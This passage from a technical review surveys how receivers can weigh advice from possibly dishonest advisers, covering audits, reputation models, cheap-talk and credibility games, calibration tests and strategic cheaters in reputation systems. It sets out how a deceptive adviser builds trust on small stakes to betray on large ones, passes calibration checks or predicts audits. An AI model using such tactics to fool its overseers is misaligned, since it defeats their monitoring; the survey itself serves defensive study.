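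The assumption that witnesses never invent anything also needs support. In Schillo's basic set-up, an agent that chose at random which three of the other 39 to watch would have an 8% chance of having seen the round described in a given false report, and a 55% chance of catching at least one of ten such reports. That might deter a rival, but a witness who wants to help a friend could take the risk and invent good rounds. The correction then makes matters worse, because with *p* = ¼ it counts each reported honest round as four, so five invented rounds become twenty.

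The receiver also has to know *p*, which it can estimate from its own observations of the witness or from what other witnesses say. If it relies on other witnesses, it needs a value of *p* for each of them too, so its estimates must eventually rest on something it observed itself.

### When most advisers are wrong

The median is a popular defence against false reports because a few extreme figures barely move it. Suppose eleven robots estimate how much of a floor the team has covered, and the true figure is 50%. Six honest robots give figures ranging from 45% to 55%, averaging 50%, and five liars say 100%. The mean is 73%. The median is the sixth-lowest figure, which is the highest honest one, 55%. If one of the honest robots also starts saying 100%, the median becomes 100%. The median has a *breakdown point* of one half, meaning that corrupt figures can move it to any value once they make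 up half or more of the total.

More elaborate methods also depend on an honest majority. The Dawid–Skene method, published in 1979, estimates each adviser's error rate by comparing its answers with the consensus. It then gives more weight to advisers with low estimated error rates, recalculates the consensus and repeats the process. When most advisers share a bias, the method gives the honest ones high estimated error rates.

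Ghasemi and Crowley tested this in simulations where the advisers score the receiver's actions and the receiver never sees the true reward. In one simulation, the receiver repeatedly chose among ten actions. A receiver using Dawid–Skene did well when 20% of the advisers were biased. At 40%, it sometimes chose worse actions, even though most advisers were still honest, and at 60% its performance collapsed. At 80%, it lost as much reward as a receiver that took the plain average of the advisers' scores.

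In a second paper, *Learning When to Trust in Contextual Social Bandits*, Ghasemi and Crowley (2026) argue that a cleverer statistic could not solve the problem. If two advisers recommend action A and eight recommend action B, it could be that the two are honest and A is better, or that the eight are honest and B is better. The receiver gets the same reports in both cases, so any rule that uses only the reports will choose wrongly in one of them.

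This argument is sound if the receiver doesn't know how many advisers are honest. A receiver that knew the honest advisers were in the minority could side with the smaller group. However, the formal proof keeps the share of honest advisers the same in both of its worlds, and as printed it doesn't work because a receiver could tell those worlds apart. In one, the corrupt advisers' fixed scores happen to be true, so all the advisers agree, while in the other they disagree.

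### Using audits to weight advisers

An *audit* is an occasional check of advice against the truth, obtained independently of any adviser. In *Objective Decoupling*, the receiver starts by giving all advisers equal weight. After each audit, it multiplies every adviser's weight by

exp(−η × |adviser's score − audit result|)

and rescales the weights so that they add up to 1. The constant η determines how harshly it punishes errors. Between audits, the receiver learns from the weighted average of the advisers' scores.

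One test used a 10 × 10 grid with a goal worth 20 points, lava worth −50 and candy whose true value was −0.1. Four fifths of the advisers scored the candy at +10 and the lava at −1. Receivers that used the mean or median of the advisers' scores chose the candy. The audits covered only the lava, but they exposed the advisers who were also lying about the candy. With η = 0.5, a single audit would cut those advisers' combined weight from 80% to about one part in ten billion.

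Subtler lies take longer to expose. If scores run from 0 to 1 and the liars' scores are off by 0.2 more than the honest advisers', it takes about 60 audits to cut the liars' combined weight from 80% to 1%. At one audit every twenty rounds, that is about 1,200 rounds.

Ghasemi and Crowley also calculate that an adviser will lose its influence if its bias is more than twice the audits' average error. They conclude that an adviser with a smaller bias is no longer effectively adversarial, but that depends on the decision. If the audits are off by 2 points on average, an adviser may get away with shifting its scores by up to 4 points. This hardly matters when the best action is 20 points better than the next, but it can reverse the choice when the difference is 1 point.

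The method also needs at least one honest adviser. Because the weights always add up to 1, the receiver never rejects all the advisers. If they all lie, it gives most weight to the ones whose lies are closest to the audit results.

### Advisers who lie only on some subjects

The audits of the lava worked because the same advisers lied about both the lava and the candy. An adviser who was honest about lava and lied only about candy would have kept its weight. *Learning When to Trust* deals with such advisers, who are truthful in some situations and biased in others. An adviser can also change over time, for example by waiting to lie until the stakes rise, but here the lies depend only on the situation.

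The simulation had ten advisers. Two were honest, and five were yes-men who gave every action a score of about 1. The other three were *contextual liars*, who told the truth in half of all situations and inverted the scores in the other half. To see what this does to the mean and the median, suppose that a good action is really worth 0.9 and a bad one 0.1, that the three liars all lie in the same situations, and that they report 1 minus the true value when they do:

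| | Good action | Bad action |
|---|---|---|
| **Mean, liars truthful** | 0.95 | 0.55 |
| **Mean, liars lying** | 0.71 | 0.79 |
| **Median, liars truthful** | 0.95 | 0.55 |
| **Median, liars lying** | 0.95 | 0.95 |

When the deceptive advisers lie, the mean ranks the bad action higher and the median ranks the two actions equally. In the simulation, receivers that used either measure lost reward at a steady rate. The median did worse than the mean, which this simple calculation does not explain. In half of the situations in the table, both measures rank the actions correctly, so "80% adversarial" is too strong a description of them.

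The receiver could have identified the yes-men without audits, since an adviser who gives every action the same score conveys no information. But excluding them would leave three liars against two honest advisers, and the liars would still win the vote whenever they lied.

Ghasemi and Crowley's solution is to give each adviser a separate trust score for each situation:

trust = 1 / (1 + e^(−θ·x))

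Here *x* is a list of 20 numbers that describe the situation, and θ is a list of weights for that adviser. The receiver adjusts these weights only after an audit, which reveals whether the chosen action was good. It then marks each adviser as right or wrong and raises or lowers its trust in that adviser for similar situations. In every round, the receiver also estimates what each action is worth from the advisers' scores, weighted by trust.

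The receiver's total loss of reward levelled off near 100 points, while the losses with the mean and the median kept growing. The honest advisers ended up with most of the weight and the yes-men with very little. The liars' weight was in between. It rose in situations where they told the truth and fell in the others, which a single trust score per adviser could not have done.

The method failed to learn when the receiver audited fewer than about 1% of rounds. It improved steeply as audits increased to about 5% of rounds, and little after that. These percentages would be too low if the lies were concentrated in rare situations. If an adviser lies in 5% of situations and the receiver audits 5% of rounds at random, only one round in 400 has both a lie and an audit. A receiver that knows which situations matter most should audit those more often.

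The paper also compares the two mistakes a receiver can make about an adviser. Trusting a liar biases the receiver's estimates in a way that more data of the same kind will not correct, while distrusting an honest adviser only wastes information. If the receiver discards three quarters of its usable reports, the bound on its loss roughly doubles. This is a reason to be slow to trust when there are many advisers, though it is less convincing when there is only one.

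The simulated liars switched between truth and lies at a flat boundary, which suited the method because its trust score can represent that kind of boundary. Ghasemi and Crowley acknowledge that they have not tested the method with real annotators or with advisers whose behaviour changes, and that they assume nobody can tamper with the audits.

### Whether the advisers are still needed

A receiver that gets audits has information that a receiver using the median does not. *Objective Decoupling* doesn't describe any of the rival methods as using the audits, so its comparison can't show how much of the advantage comes from the weighting rule and how much from the audits.

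*Learning When to Trust* describes two better comparisons. One receiver ignores the advisers and learns only from the same number of audits. Another is told in advance when each adviser is reliable, which sets an upper limit on what weighting can achieve. The audit-only receiver matters more because it would show whether advisers are needed at all. In a run of 5,000 rounds with a 5% audit rate, it would have about 250 audits to learn from, and if those were enough, advisers would be unnecessary. Ghasemi and Crowley do not include this receiver in the results they discuss.

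The advisers probably help, since ten scores every round contain far more information than one yes-or-no answer every twenty rounds. But the simulations show only that audits and trust weights together do better than consensus without audits.

### Learning from one's own results

A receiver that acts on advice often finds out how well it went and can learn from that whom to trust. Derstroff, Cerrato and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Peer Learning* with groups of agents that each practised on their own copy of the same task. At every step, an agent asked its peers what they would do in its place, then chose among their suggestions and its own, usually favouring peers it trusted more. One of the three ways of measuring trust used the same simple rule, with a fixed learning rate, that Diaconescu and colleagues used for comparison. The agent updated its trust in a peer using the reward from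 following that peer's advice plus the discounted value of the next situation, as estimated by the agent's own value function. The learning rate was 0.99, so each update replaced almost all of the old trust value.

To test the method, the researchers added a saboteur to a task where agents had to reach a goal at the edge of a square room. The saboteur always recommended moving away from the goal. The agents earned a reward only on arrival, so a step in the wrong direction did not reduce their immediate reward, and a receiver that looked only at immediate rewards would not have noticed the sabotage. The value function can reveal it, because a position further from the goal has a lower expected future reward. Agents that combined all three measures of trust learned to ignore the saboteur and still did better than an agent training alone.

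Trust mattered much less when all the peers were honest. In a room 27 squares wide, agents that chose among the suggestions at random averaged 69 points, compared with 58 for agents that used trust and 32 for an agent on its own. In a room 21 squares wide, agents that chose at random averaged 68, agents that used trust 72, and an agent on its own 46. Most of the benefit therefore came from having other suggestions to try.

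This kind of trust is only as reliable as the receiver's own value function. Derstroff and colleagues point out that early in training, when that function is still poor, an agent that judges advice by it might reject good advice from an expert. The receiver also has to follow some bad advice to learn from it, which is harmless in a simulated room but might not be elsewhere.

Fung, Hailes and colleagues (2022), in *Trust-based Consensus in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Systems*, used rewards to teach agents which neighbours to ignore. Up to 100 agents on a square grid had to agree on a value of 0 or 1, where 1 was correct. Reliable agents started with the correct value in at least 70% of cases. In each round, they kept their own value or copied one from a neighbour they trusted, choosing at random. Unreliable agents always sent 0. If all the agents trusted each other, the false value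 could spread through the whole grid.

After 20,000 practice games, the agents reached the correct value more often than agents that trusted all their neighbours. But they were not very good at telling reliable neighbours from unreliable ones, and often ignored both. Most of them started with the correct value, so being reluctant to listen to any neighbour was already a reasonable strategy.

During training, an agent received +1 if it and all its neighbours held the value 1, and −1 otherwise, so the correct answer was built into the reward. If the reward had been for agreement on either value, the agents would have received just as much when they all held 0, and would have had no reason to ignore the unreliable ones. They also trained with the same neighbours throughout, so they learned whom to ignore in one particular grid, not how to judge an unfamiliar neighbour.

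### Personal experience and hearsay compared

Babashov and Gini (2026), in *Trust-Aware Reinforcement Learning Agents in the Iterated Prisoners’ Dilemma*, compared agents that judged partners from their own experience with agents that relied on witnesses. Each agent played 25 rounds against each of 47 strategies, and the researchers repeated the tournament five times. The average scores per match were:

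| Type of opponent | Personal experience | Hearsay |
|---|---|---|
| **Fixed rules** | 66.00 | 66.00 |
| **Partly random** | 55.17 | 54.77 |
| **Probing** | 33.20 | 50.40 |
| **Deceptive** | 55.33 | 56.60 |
| **Evolutionary or group-aware** | 72.69 | 72.69 |
| **All 47** | 61.39 | 63.32 |

The overall difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.69). Almost all of it comes from the probing strategies, which defect early to find out whether a partner can be exploited. Witness warnings may well be most useful against these strategies, because an agent without a warning has to be cheated before it can recognize them. This would fit Schillo's finding that witnesses helped most when agents could observe little themselves.

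However, the experiment is weak evidence for hearsay. A third type of agent combined its own experience with witness reports and got the same score as the hearsay agent against every type of opponent, which suggests that its own experience had no effect. Babashov and Gini did not test the parts of their agents separately, so the difference may not come from the trust model. One agent in the tournament sent false reports, but the results give only that agent's own score, not the score of a hearsay agent that listened to it.

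The payoffs are a more basic problem. A player facing a defector gets 0 for cooperating and −1 for defecting, so even a receiver certain that its partner will defect earns more in that round by cooperating. In a prisoner's dilemma, it would earn more by defecting. Trusting the wrong partner or believing a dishonest witness therefore lowers the receiver's payoff much less than it normally would.

### What each method needs from outside

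Each of these methods relies on something that the advisers' agreement cannot supply:

| Method | Outside anchor | When the anchor fails |
|---|---|---|
| **Majority or median** | A reason to believe that most advisers are honest | The advisers share a bias or a source |
| **Combining witnesses** | Dated reports that the receiver can compare with its own observations | Witnesses invent rounds that the receiver did not see |
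| **Correcting for hidden reports** | A separate estimate of how much each witness hides | Witnesses invent good reports for friends |
| **Audit-based weights** | Checks that no adviser can influence | The audits miss the situations in which advisers lie |
| **Trust learned from results** | A reward that reflects the real goal | The harm appears late or never affects the reward |
| **Confirmation** | Independent evidence for the receiver's belief | The belief came from the same advisers |

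Another possible anchor is a group member whom everyone knows to be genuine. Hajaj, Yu and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Coordination on Social Networks*, tested this with 556 people in 1,080 games. Twenty players had one minute to settle on the same colour, red or green, while up to five hidden adversaries tried to stop them. Each player could see only their neighbours in a network. In some games, up to five of the twenty were marked as genuine on their neighbours' screens.

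Marking genuine players made almost no difference overall. It helped only when there were five adversaries and the players could send each other messages. So knowing who is trustworthy may not be enough if those people have no good way to share what they know.

The adversaries in these games also blended in. They chose the colour opposed to their neighbours' majority only slightly more than half the time, and rarely sent messages that plainly contradicted what they could see. Hajaj and colleagues suspect that the adversaries were trying to avoid detection. A receiver that looked for members who behaved differently from the group would have had little evidence to identify them.

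A receiver with a limited number of audits should use some of them on questions where all its advisers agree, even though agreement looks safe. If it audits only disagreements, it will never discover a mistake that all its advisers share.

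## Advisers who earn credibility in order to spend it

A receiver that counts kept promises, infers goals or audits advice treats an adviser's past honesty as evidence that the adviser will stay honest. An adviser that looks ahead can exploit this by telling the truth when the stakes are low and lying when they are high. Economists have studied such advisers since the 1980s, in games where the receiver knows that the adviser may betray it.

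### What a single piece of advice can convey

The theory starts with one adviser, one receiver and one decision. In *Strategic Information Transmission*, Crawford and Sobel (1982) ask how much an informed adviser can tell a receiver when the two want somewhat different outcomes. In the standard example, the truth is a number θ between 0 and 1, with all values equally likely. The receiver wants its action to equal θ, the adviser wants the action to equal θ + b, and each loses the square of the distance between the action and its own ideal.

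Suppose θ is the share of a wing that a team still has to cover, and the receiver decides what share of the next hour to spend there. The adviser wants the receiver to spend 0.1 more than it needs to. If the receiver believed exact figures, the adviser would inflate every figure by 0.1, so the receiver has no reason to believe them. But it can believe a vaguer report, in which the adviser says "little left" when θ is below 0.3 and "a lot left" when it is above. The receiver then spends 0.15 or 0.65 of the hour, the midpoints of the two ranges. When θ is exactly 0.3, the adviser wants the receiver to spend 0.4, which is equally far from 0.15 and 0.65. It prefers the smaller share when θ is lower and the larger share when θ is higher, so it never gains by using the wrong phrase.

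The number of ranges an adviser can credibly distinguish is the largest N for which 2N(N − 1)b is less than 1:

| Adviser's bias (b) | Most ranges it can distinguish |
|---|---|
| 0.01 | 7 |
| 0.05 | 3 |
| 0.10 | 2 |
| 0.25 or more | 1 |

With only one range, the report conveys no information. Economists call this *babbling*, and it is an equilibrium at every level of bias. Crawford and Sobel proved that all equilibria divide the possible truths into ranges in this way. Kono and Kandori's *Corrigendum* (2021) corrected mistakes in the proof that such equilibria exist, and the theorem still holds.

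Lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare cover the cases of fully shared and fully opposed interests. If adviser and receiver want the same thing, there is an equilibrium in which the adviser reveals everything. If one's gain is always the other's loss, every equilibrium gives both the same payoffs as if the adviser's messages carried no information. An adviser that the receiver knows to be an enemy therefore has no influence, and it can do harm only if the receiver believes it might be a friend.

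Actual receivers may pay more attention to cheap talk than this theory recommends. In *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents*, Lorè, Zhu and Heydari (2026) let four small language models exchange one-sentence messages before each move in four repeated games. With messages, the share of rounds in which an agent chose the mutually beneficial action rose by 18 to 24 percentage points in each game. One of the games was the prisoner's dilemma, where a promise to cooperate is not credible if the game is played only once. No agent was told to deceive, so the experiment does not show how easily a liar could exploit this.

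### Friend or enemy

Sobel's *A Theory of Credibility* (1985) adds repeated interaction and doubt about the adviser's motives. The adviser is either a friend, who wants what the receiver wants, or an enemy, who wants the opposite. Because the receiver can judge the adviser only by its record, and some decisions matter more than others, an enemy has reason to tell the truth for a while.

A two-round example shows why. Suppose the stake is 1 point in the first round and 10 in the second. The receiver gains the stake if it follows true advice, loses it if it follows false advice, and gets nothing if it ignores the adviser. The enemy gains whatever the receiver loses. The receiver starts out 80% sure that the adviser is a friend, and it learns after each round whether the advice was true.

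In round two, the enemy has no future to protect, so it lies. In round one, it compares two plans:

- If it lies at once, it gains 1 point, but the receiver then knows that it is an enemy and ignores it. The total is 1.
- If it tells the truth first, it loses 1 point and then gains 10. The total is 9.

So the enemy tells the truth in round one, exactly as a friend would. Bayes' rule then gives

P(friend | truthful report) = (0.8 × 1) / (0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 1) = 0.8

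The receiver has learned nothing from the adviser's good record. It still follows the advice in round two because doing so gains 6 points on average (0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 10), with a 20% chance of losing 10.

A longer record would not help if the stakes were so low that any enemy would also have told the truth. After 100 such rounds, the probability is still 80%, while the beta average has risen to 101/102, or 0.99.

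The record becomes informative only if an enemy would sometimes have lied. If it lies in round one with probability *q*, a truthful report multiplies the odds of a friend, initially 4 to 1, by 1/(1 − *q*):

| Chance that an enemy lies in round one | Probability of a friend after a truthful report | Chance of losing 10 in round two |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.80 | 20% |
| 25% | 0.84 | 16% |
| 50% | 0.89 | 11% |
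| 75% | 0.94 | 6% |
| 100% | 1.00 | 0% |

An early lie is good for the receiver. It leaves the receiver 2 points worse off than a truthful report would (a loss of 1 instead of a gain of 1), but it saves the 10 points that the enemy would have taken later. An enemy that understands the game will not lie early as long as the second stake is more than twice the first.

When the receiver is more suspicious, the enemy has to take some risks. *Reputation Pays* (Salonen and Wiberg, 1987) describes a board that fills the same post five times. A safe candidate is always worth 0.5 to the board. A more able one is worth 1 if he follows the board's policy and 0 if he follows his own, and the board thinks there is a one in three chance that he shares its goals. For a single term, it would choose the safe candidate. Over five terms, it hires the able one at least four times. If he opposes the board's goals,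 he follows its policy for three terms, then does so in the fourth with probability 1/2. Following it in the fourth term raises the board's belief that he shares its goals from 1/3 to 1/2, which is just enough for the board to consider him for a fifth term, in which an opposed candidate would follow his own policy.

The board benefits from not knowing the candidate's type. Its expected total is 3 + 2/3 + 1/2, or about 4.2. If it had known the type from the start, it would have averaged only 3.3, because it would never have hired an opposed candidate and so would have missed his years of good behaviour. In the two-round example, the receiver averages 7 points but would have averaged 8.8 if it had known the adviser's type. The results differ because the board risks the same amount each term, while the receiver puts most of its points at risk in the round where an enemy is certain to lie.

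Bils, Judd and Smith (2024) study a known adversary that creates a different false impression. The adversary is a spy that may or may not have a secret source. A spy with a source leaves its information unused for a while to appear ignorant, and the target then acts on its plans more openly. A consistency check on what the spy says would miss this deception, because it consists of not acting.

### Liars who pass as mistaken

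In the two-round example, the adviser loses all credibility after one lie, because a friend with perfect information would never have been wrong. *Using Privileged Information To Manipulate Markets* (Benabou and Laroque, 1992) extends Sobel's model to advisers whose own information is unreliable, such as company insiders or market gurus. A false announcement might then be an honest mistake, so the public never becomes certain that the adviser is dishonest, and an opportunist can manipulate prices repeatedly.

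A simplified case shows how much noise protects a liar. Suppose every round has the same stake, friends report what they see, and enemies always report the opposite. The receiver again starts out 80% sure that the adviser is a friend, and permanently drops the adviser once it seems more likely to be an enemy. If the adviser's information is right 60% of the time, a wrong report multiplies the odds that the adviser is a friend by only 0.4/0.6, and a correct report multiplies them by 0.6/0.4.

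| Accuracy of the adviser's information | Average rounds before the receiver drops an enemy | Receiver's total loss by then, in stakes | Chance of ever dropping a friend |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1 | 1 | 0% |
| 90% | 1.25 | 1 | 11% |
| 75% | 4 | 2 | 11% |
| 60% | 20 | 4 | 20% |

Noise makes each lie less harmful, because the enemy is often mistaken about the truth and accidentally gives good advice. But the enemy goes undetected for so much longer that the total damage still rises. Noise also raises the chance of a false alarm. An enemy that sometimes told the truth on purpose could go undetected for even longer.

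Such an adviser may lie even when its reputation is high. *Political Correctness* (Morris, 2001) finds, in a related model, that a biased adviser invests most in its reputation when that reputation is middling. When its reputation is very high or very low, a single report hardly changes what the receiver thinks of it, so the adviser lies most of the time. This holds when later decisions matter much more to the adviser than the present one. In Morris's example, if both matter equally, the biased adviser never tells the truth when it goes against its bias.

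Benabou and Laroque propose restricting trading by insiders, at least where nobody can easily verify their announcements. This takes away the profit from lying, so the receiver has less need to detect lies.

### Honest advisers who avoid looking biased

Morris asks whether a friendly adviser would tell the truth, which Sobel, and Benabou and Laroque, had assumed. In one of his examples, an investor takes advice from someone who may be honest or may want to unload surplus stock. An honest adviser wants what the investor wants, while a biased one always wants him to buy more. The adviser's information is right with probability γ, and after the decision the investor learns whether buying was a good idea. The adviser's reputation is the probability the investor assigns to the adviser being honest.

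In the last round, an honest adviser reports what it sees and a biased one always says "buy". In the round before, a biased adviser also says "buy" more often than an honest one, so saying it looks suspicious even when it is right. With γ = 0.75 and a starting reputation of 0.80, Morris's formulas give these new reputations:

| Advice | Outcome | If a biased adviser always says "buy" | If it says "buy" half the time on bad news |
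|---|---|---|---|
| **"Buy"** | Right | 0.75 | 0.77 |
| **"Buy"** | Wrong | 0.50 | 0.62 |
| **"Don't buy"** | Right or wrong | 1.00 | 0.89 |

An honest adviser with good news about the stock can therefore either say "buy" and lose some of its reputation, or falsely say "don't buy" and gain some. It cares about its reputation only because it wants the investor to listen next time, when its advice will again be useful to him.

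In the example where a biased adviser always says "buy", an honest adviser has little reason to lie. Suppose the honest adviser thinks a purchase has a 75% chance of being good. A truthful "buy" leads the investor to put the chance at 67%, while a false "don't buy" leads the investor to put it at 25%, which could badly distort the first decision. The lie brings only a modest gain in influence over the second decision. The investor would then take a "buy" to mean 75%, whereas after a truthful first "buy" it would mean 65% if that purchase had turned out well and 58% if it had not. Under Morris's formulas, these figures imply that the honest adviser gains by lying only if the second decision matters about 34 times as much as the first.

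Such ratios are plausible, since advisers often start with trivial questions. Morris proves that when the later decision is important enough, the early advice conveys nothing. As honest advisers start to say "don't buy" regardless of what they know, saying "buy" makes an adviser look more biased, so biased advisers stop saying it too. In the end, nobody's advice depends on the facts, and it can't be used to tell honest advisers from biased ones.

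This is another reason to doubt a record that an adviser built up at low stakes. An enemy tells the truth when stakes are low to gain credibility, and an honest adviser may distort its advice for the same purpose.

The effect depends on the investor knowing which way a biased adviser would lean. Sobel's enemy just wants the receiver to be wrong, so neither answer looks suspicious in itself and honest advisers lose nothing by telling the truth. They can also be truthful if they have perfect information and care enough about the future, or if they can prove afterwards what they knew. *Careerist Experts and Political Incorrectness* (Chen and Ishida, 2014) finds circumstances in which unbiased experts distort their advice in the opposite direction, deliberately taking the suspicious-looking position for the sake of their reputation. A receiver therefore can't correct for the distortion with a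 simple rule such as discounting every "don't buy".

According to Morris, keeping track of an adviser's history can restrain biased advisers and help to identify them. If honest advisers still tell the truth, the receiver is better off. The receiver is worse off when the adviser cares more about its reputation than about the decision at hand.

### Passing a test without knowing anything

Some advisers give probabilities, such as "there is a 70% chance that the storeroom is clear". A common test of such advisers is *calibration*: of the storerooms that an adviser gave a 70% chance of being clear, about 70% should be clear.

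An adviser can pass this test with little knowledge. If half of all storerooms are clear, an adviser who says "50%" every time is perfectly calibrated but no use to anyone deciding which one to enter. In *Asymptotic Calibration* (1998), Dean Foster and Rakesh Vohra showed that even a forecaster who knows nothing, including the overall rate, can become calibrated in the long run, whatever the outcomes are.

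The forecaster has to randomise, because a fixed rule would fail against an opponent who makes it rain exactly when the forecast is below 50%. Every forecast of 30%, for example, would be followed by rain. If the forecaster instead chooses at random between two neighbouring figures, such as 49% and 51%, after the opponent has set the weather, the opponent can't make both badly wrong. The forecaster uses its past errors to set the odds of each draw, so that the errors at each figure gradually average out.

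Alvaro Sandroni extended the result to a very wide class of tests in *The Reproducible Properties of Correct Forecasts* (2003). The tests reach a verdict after a fixed number of rounds, using only the forecasts and the outcomes. They must also be fair to real experts, in the sense that someone who knows the true probabilities passes with a high probability, say 95%, whatever those probabilities are. Sandroni showed that an ignorant forecaster can pass any such test with the same 95% probability, whatever the outcomes. The argument treats the test as a game between the forecaster and nature:

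1. Suppose the forecaster knew how nature chose the outcomes, including any randomness. It could announce the true probabilities and would pass with a probability of at least 95%.
2. So for every strategy of nature's, there is a reply that passes.
3. By John von Neumann's minimax theorem, the forecaster then has a single randomised strategy that does equally well against all of nature's strategies, so it doesn't need to know which one it faces.

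A receiver can escape this result by dropping one of the assumptions behind it. It can rule out some patterns of outcomes in advance, but the test may then fail an expert who correctly predicts one of them. It can also compare forecasters. Nabil Al-Najjar and Jonathan Weinstein showed in *Comparative Testing of Experts* (2008) that if one of two forecasters knows the true probabilities, a test can identify it unless the other's forecasts are also close to the truth. The receiver has no such guarantee if it doesn't know whether either forecaster is informed. Eddie Dekel and Yossi Feinberg, in *Non-Bayesian Testing of a Stochastic Prediction* (2006), studied tests that require a complete theory at the start and have no time limit. Some of these can expose an ignorant forecaster, but the receiver may have to act before there is a verdict.

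An informed enemy can also mislead while staying well calibrated. Suppose it says "70% likely to be clear" about 100 storerooms, and 70 of them are clear, but the 30 blocked rooms include all ten of the important ones. Its overall calibration would look perfect, though checking the important rooms separately would reveal the problem. But by Sandroni's theorem, even an ignorant forecaster could pass a test that combined both checks, as long as the test reliably passes real experts. To find out whether advice is useful, the receiver has to compare the decisions it makes using the advice with those it would have made without it.

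### Reputation systems and planned cheating

Researchers often test reputation systems on agents that cheat at random, which doesn't show how the systems handle planned cheating. In *Smart Cheaters Do Prosper*, Kerr and Cohen (2009) built sellers that cheat strategically and used them to test five published systems, two of which Cohen had helped to design. In Tran and Cohen's system, buyers learn only from their own purchases. Jøsang and Ismail's beta system pools every buyer's reports. TRAVOS and Yu and Singh's system use other buyers' reports only when a buyer's own experience is insufficient. In Basic Trunits, the market operator gives sellers units of trust. For each sale, a seller must deposit units in proportion to the sale's value, and it loses them if it cheats.

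The simulated market had 100 buyers and 750 sellers. A third of the sellers were honest, a third cheated in half of their sales at random, and a third used whichever strategy was under test. Each figure below is the average profit of a cheating seller as a percentage of an honest seller's, over the second half of a 1,000-day run:

| System | Random cheating | Honest on small sales, dishonest on large ones | Honest for a while, then cheating before reports arrive | New account after cheating | Several strategies at once |
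|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Tran and Cohen** | 122% | 146% | 139% | 5,573% | 6,765% |
| **Beta** | 63% | 126% | 59% | 229% | 288% |
| **TRAVOS** | 58% | 225% | 74% | 310% | 613% |
| **Yu and Singh** | 82% | 200% | 270% | 263% | 723% |
| **Basic Trunits** | 0% | 35% | 101% | 292% | 578% |

Sellers that were honest on small sales and cheated on large ones used the same strategy as the enemy in Sobel's model. It was profitable against four of the five systems. The beta system, for instance, counts a $1 sale and a $1,000 sale as one observation each. Basic Trunits resisted the strategy because honest small sales earned too few units to cover many large frauds.

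Suppose a seller honours 20 sales worth 1 point each and then cheats on one worth 10. If every sale counts equally, the seller's beta average is still 21/23, or 0.91. If sales are weighted by value, the average is 21/32, or 0.66. But weighting by value only helps after the fraud. Just before it, the seller had cheated no one and scored 0.95 by either method. A buyer who counted only sales of around 10 points would have had no evidence then and would have given the seller a score of 1/2.

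The delay in reports was a separate weakness. Buyers did not learn whether a seller had cheated until 14 days after paying, so a dishonest seller could keep cheating while its old record still made it look reliable. The beta system and TRAVOS performed better than Kerr and Cohen had expected, because buyers had already found reliable sellers and preferred them to newcomers.

Every system failed when cheaters could abandon an account and open another. A seller with a bad record was better off with no record, and buyers' warnings applied only to the abandoned accounts. These cheaters also offered every product on the market, including ones they couldn't supply, which made it harder for buyers to find the honest sellers. Under the beta system they had 57% of an honest seller's sales but 229% of its profit, because a seller that ships nothing keeps the whole price, while an honest one keeps a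 quarter of it.

The sellers in the last column didn't know which system they faced. They ran several strategies through separate accounts, and the unsuccessful accounts just sold little. Keeping a trust model's design secret therefore gave no protection.

Kerr and Cohen's tests favored the systems in some respects, since buyers always reported truthfully and saw each other's reports, and nobody had tuned the cheating strategies. But two thirds of the sellers were cheats, and new accounts were free. A receiver that deals with a few identifiable advisers would not face the most profitable strategies in the table, but it would still face an adviser that is honest on small matters and dishonest on large ones.

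Making trust harder to regain after each betrayal can stop an adviser from repeating the cycle forever. Salehi-Abari and White (2010) proved that an agent can exploit four trust models indefinitely by alternating between cooperation and defection in a suitable rhythm. No fixed rhythm can indefinitely exploit a fifth model, which requires more cooperation after each betrayal to restore the same level of trust. But this model can't prevent the first betrayal, and Sobel's enemy needs only one.

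### Limiting what a betrayal can earn

A receiver that can't identify an enemy in advance can still reduce what the enemy gains from betrayal. If it can split the 10-point decision into ten 1-point decisions and see each result before making the next, an enemy can lie only once and gains 1 point instead of 10.

If the stakes have to grow, they can grow gradually. In the two-round example, the enemy gained by waiting because the second stake was more than twice the first. With stakes of 1, 1.9, 3.6, 6.9 and 10, an enemy does best to lie immediately, because it would lose more by reporting truthfully until the final round than it would gain by lying then. The receiver loses 1 point and learns that the adviser is an enemy.

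This works only if truthful reports hurt the enemy. A patient adviser that loses nothing by telling the truth will wait for the largest stake, however slowly the stakes rise. The receiver then needs to limit its total risk across all advice whose results are still unknown. Otherwise, the adviser can tell many lies before the first is discovered. Basic Trunits enforces such a limit by holding each deposit until the buyer reports back.

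Random checks reduce the value of a lie further. Suppose an adviser gains *s* from a lie that goes unnoticed, and loses future business worth *F* if a check exposes the lie before the receiver acts on it. Lying doesn't pay if the probability of a check is higher than

s / (s + F)

If *F* = 10, the receiver has to check 9% of the advice when the stake is 1 and 50% when the stake is 10. In the last round *F* is zero, so only certain detection removes the incentive to lie. This is why Kerr and Cohen consider a seller who is about to leave the market so hard to deal with.

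Checking all advice at the same rate is therefore wasteful. If an adviser gives 100 pieces of advice and lies in the five most important, ten random checks have a 42% chance of catching a lie, but ten random checks among the 20 most important have a 98% chance. The receiver should still check some of the other advice, so that lying there also carries a risk of being caught. All of this assumes that the adviser can't predict which advice the receiver will check.

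A receiver can also give more weight to truthful reports that required the adviser to give something up. A truthful report is evidence of a friend only to the extent that an enemy would have been less likely to make it. If the adviser's credibility can earn it at most 10 points in future, an enemy will give up 1 point to keep that credibility, but not 12. A robot that directs a teammate to a large group of uncovered cells it could have claimed for itself has therefore provided better evidence that it is a friend than one that has correctly reported that a hundred cupboards were empty.

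However, the adviser has to actually give something up. In Morris's model, an adviser that says "don't buy" seems to make a sacrifice, but the size of that sacrifice depends on how far the investor believes the advice. As more advisers say it for the sake of their reputation, the investor gives it less weight and the sacrifice shrinks to nothing. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* considers advisers who lose something by the act of lying itself, which makes a statement a costly signal instead of cheap talk. A deposit that the adviser forfeits for false advice has this effect whatever the receiver believes, but somebody has to hold the deposit and establish what was true.

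## Advisers who can predict the check

An adviser that knows how the receiver reasons can often predict which advice the receiver will check. It can run the receiver's calculation on different actions and pick the ones that lead the receiver to the conclusion the adviser wants.

In *ℵ-IPOMDP*, Alon, Barnby and colleagues (2026) propose a defence for receivers that can't reason as deeply as such an adviser. The receiver checks whether the adviser behaves like any partner it knows how to model and, if not, stops cooperating. It doesn't try to work out what the adviser is planning. In the name, ℵ is the Hebrew letter aleph, and IPOMDP is the abbreviation of a standard framework for agents that hold beliefs about one another's beliefs.

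### How deeply an agent can model its partner

An agent's *depth of mentalising* is the number of layers of "I think that you think" that it can compute. Alon and colleagues number the levels from −1:

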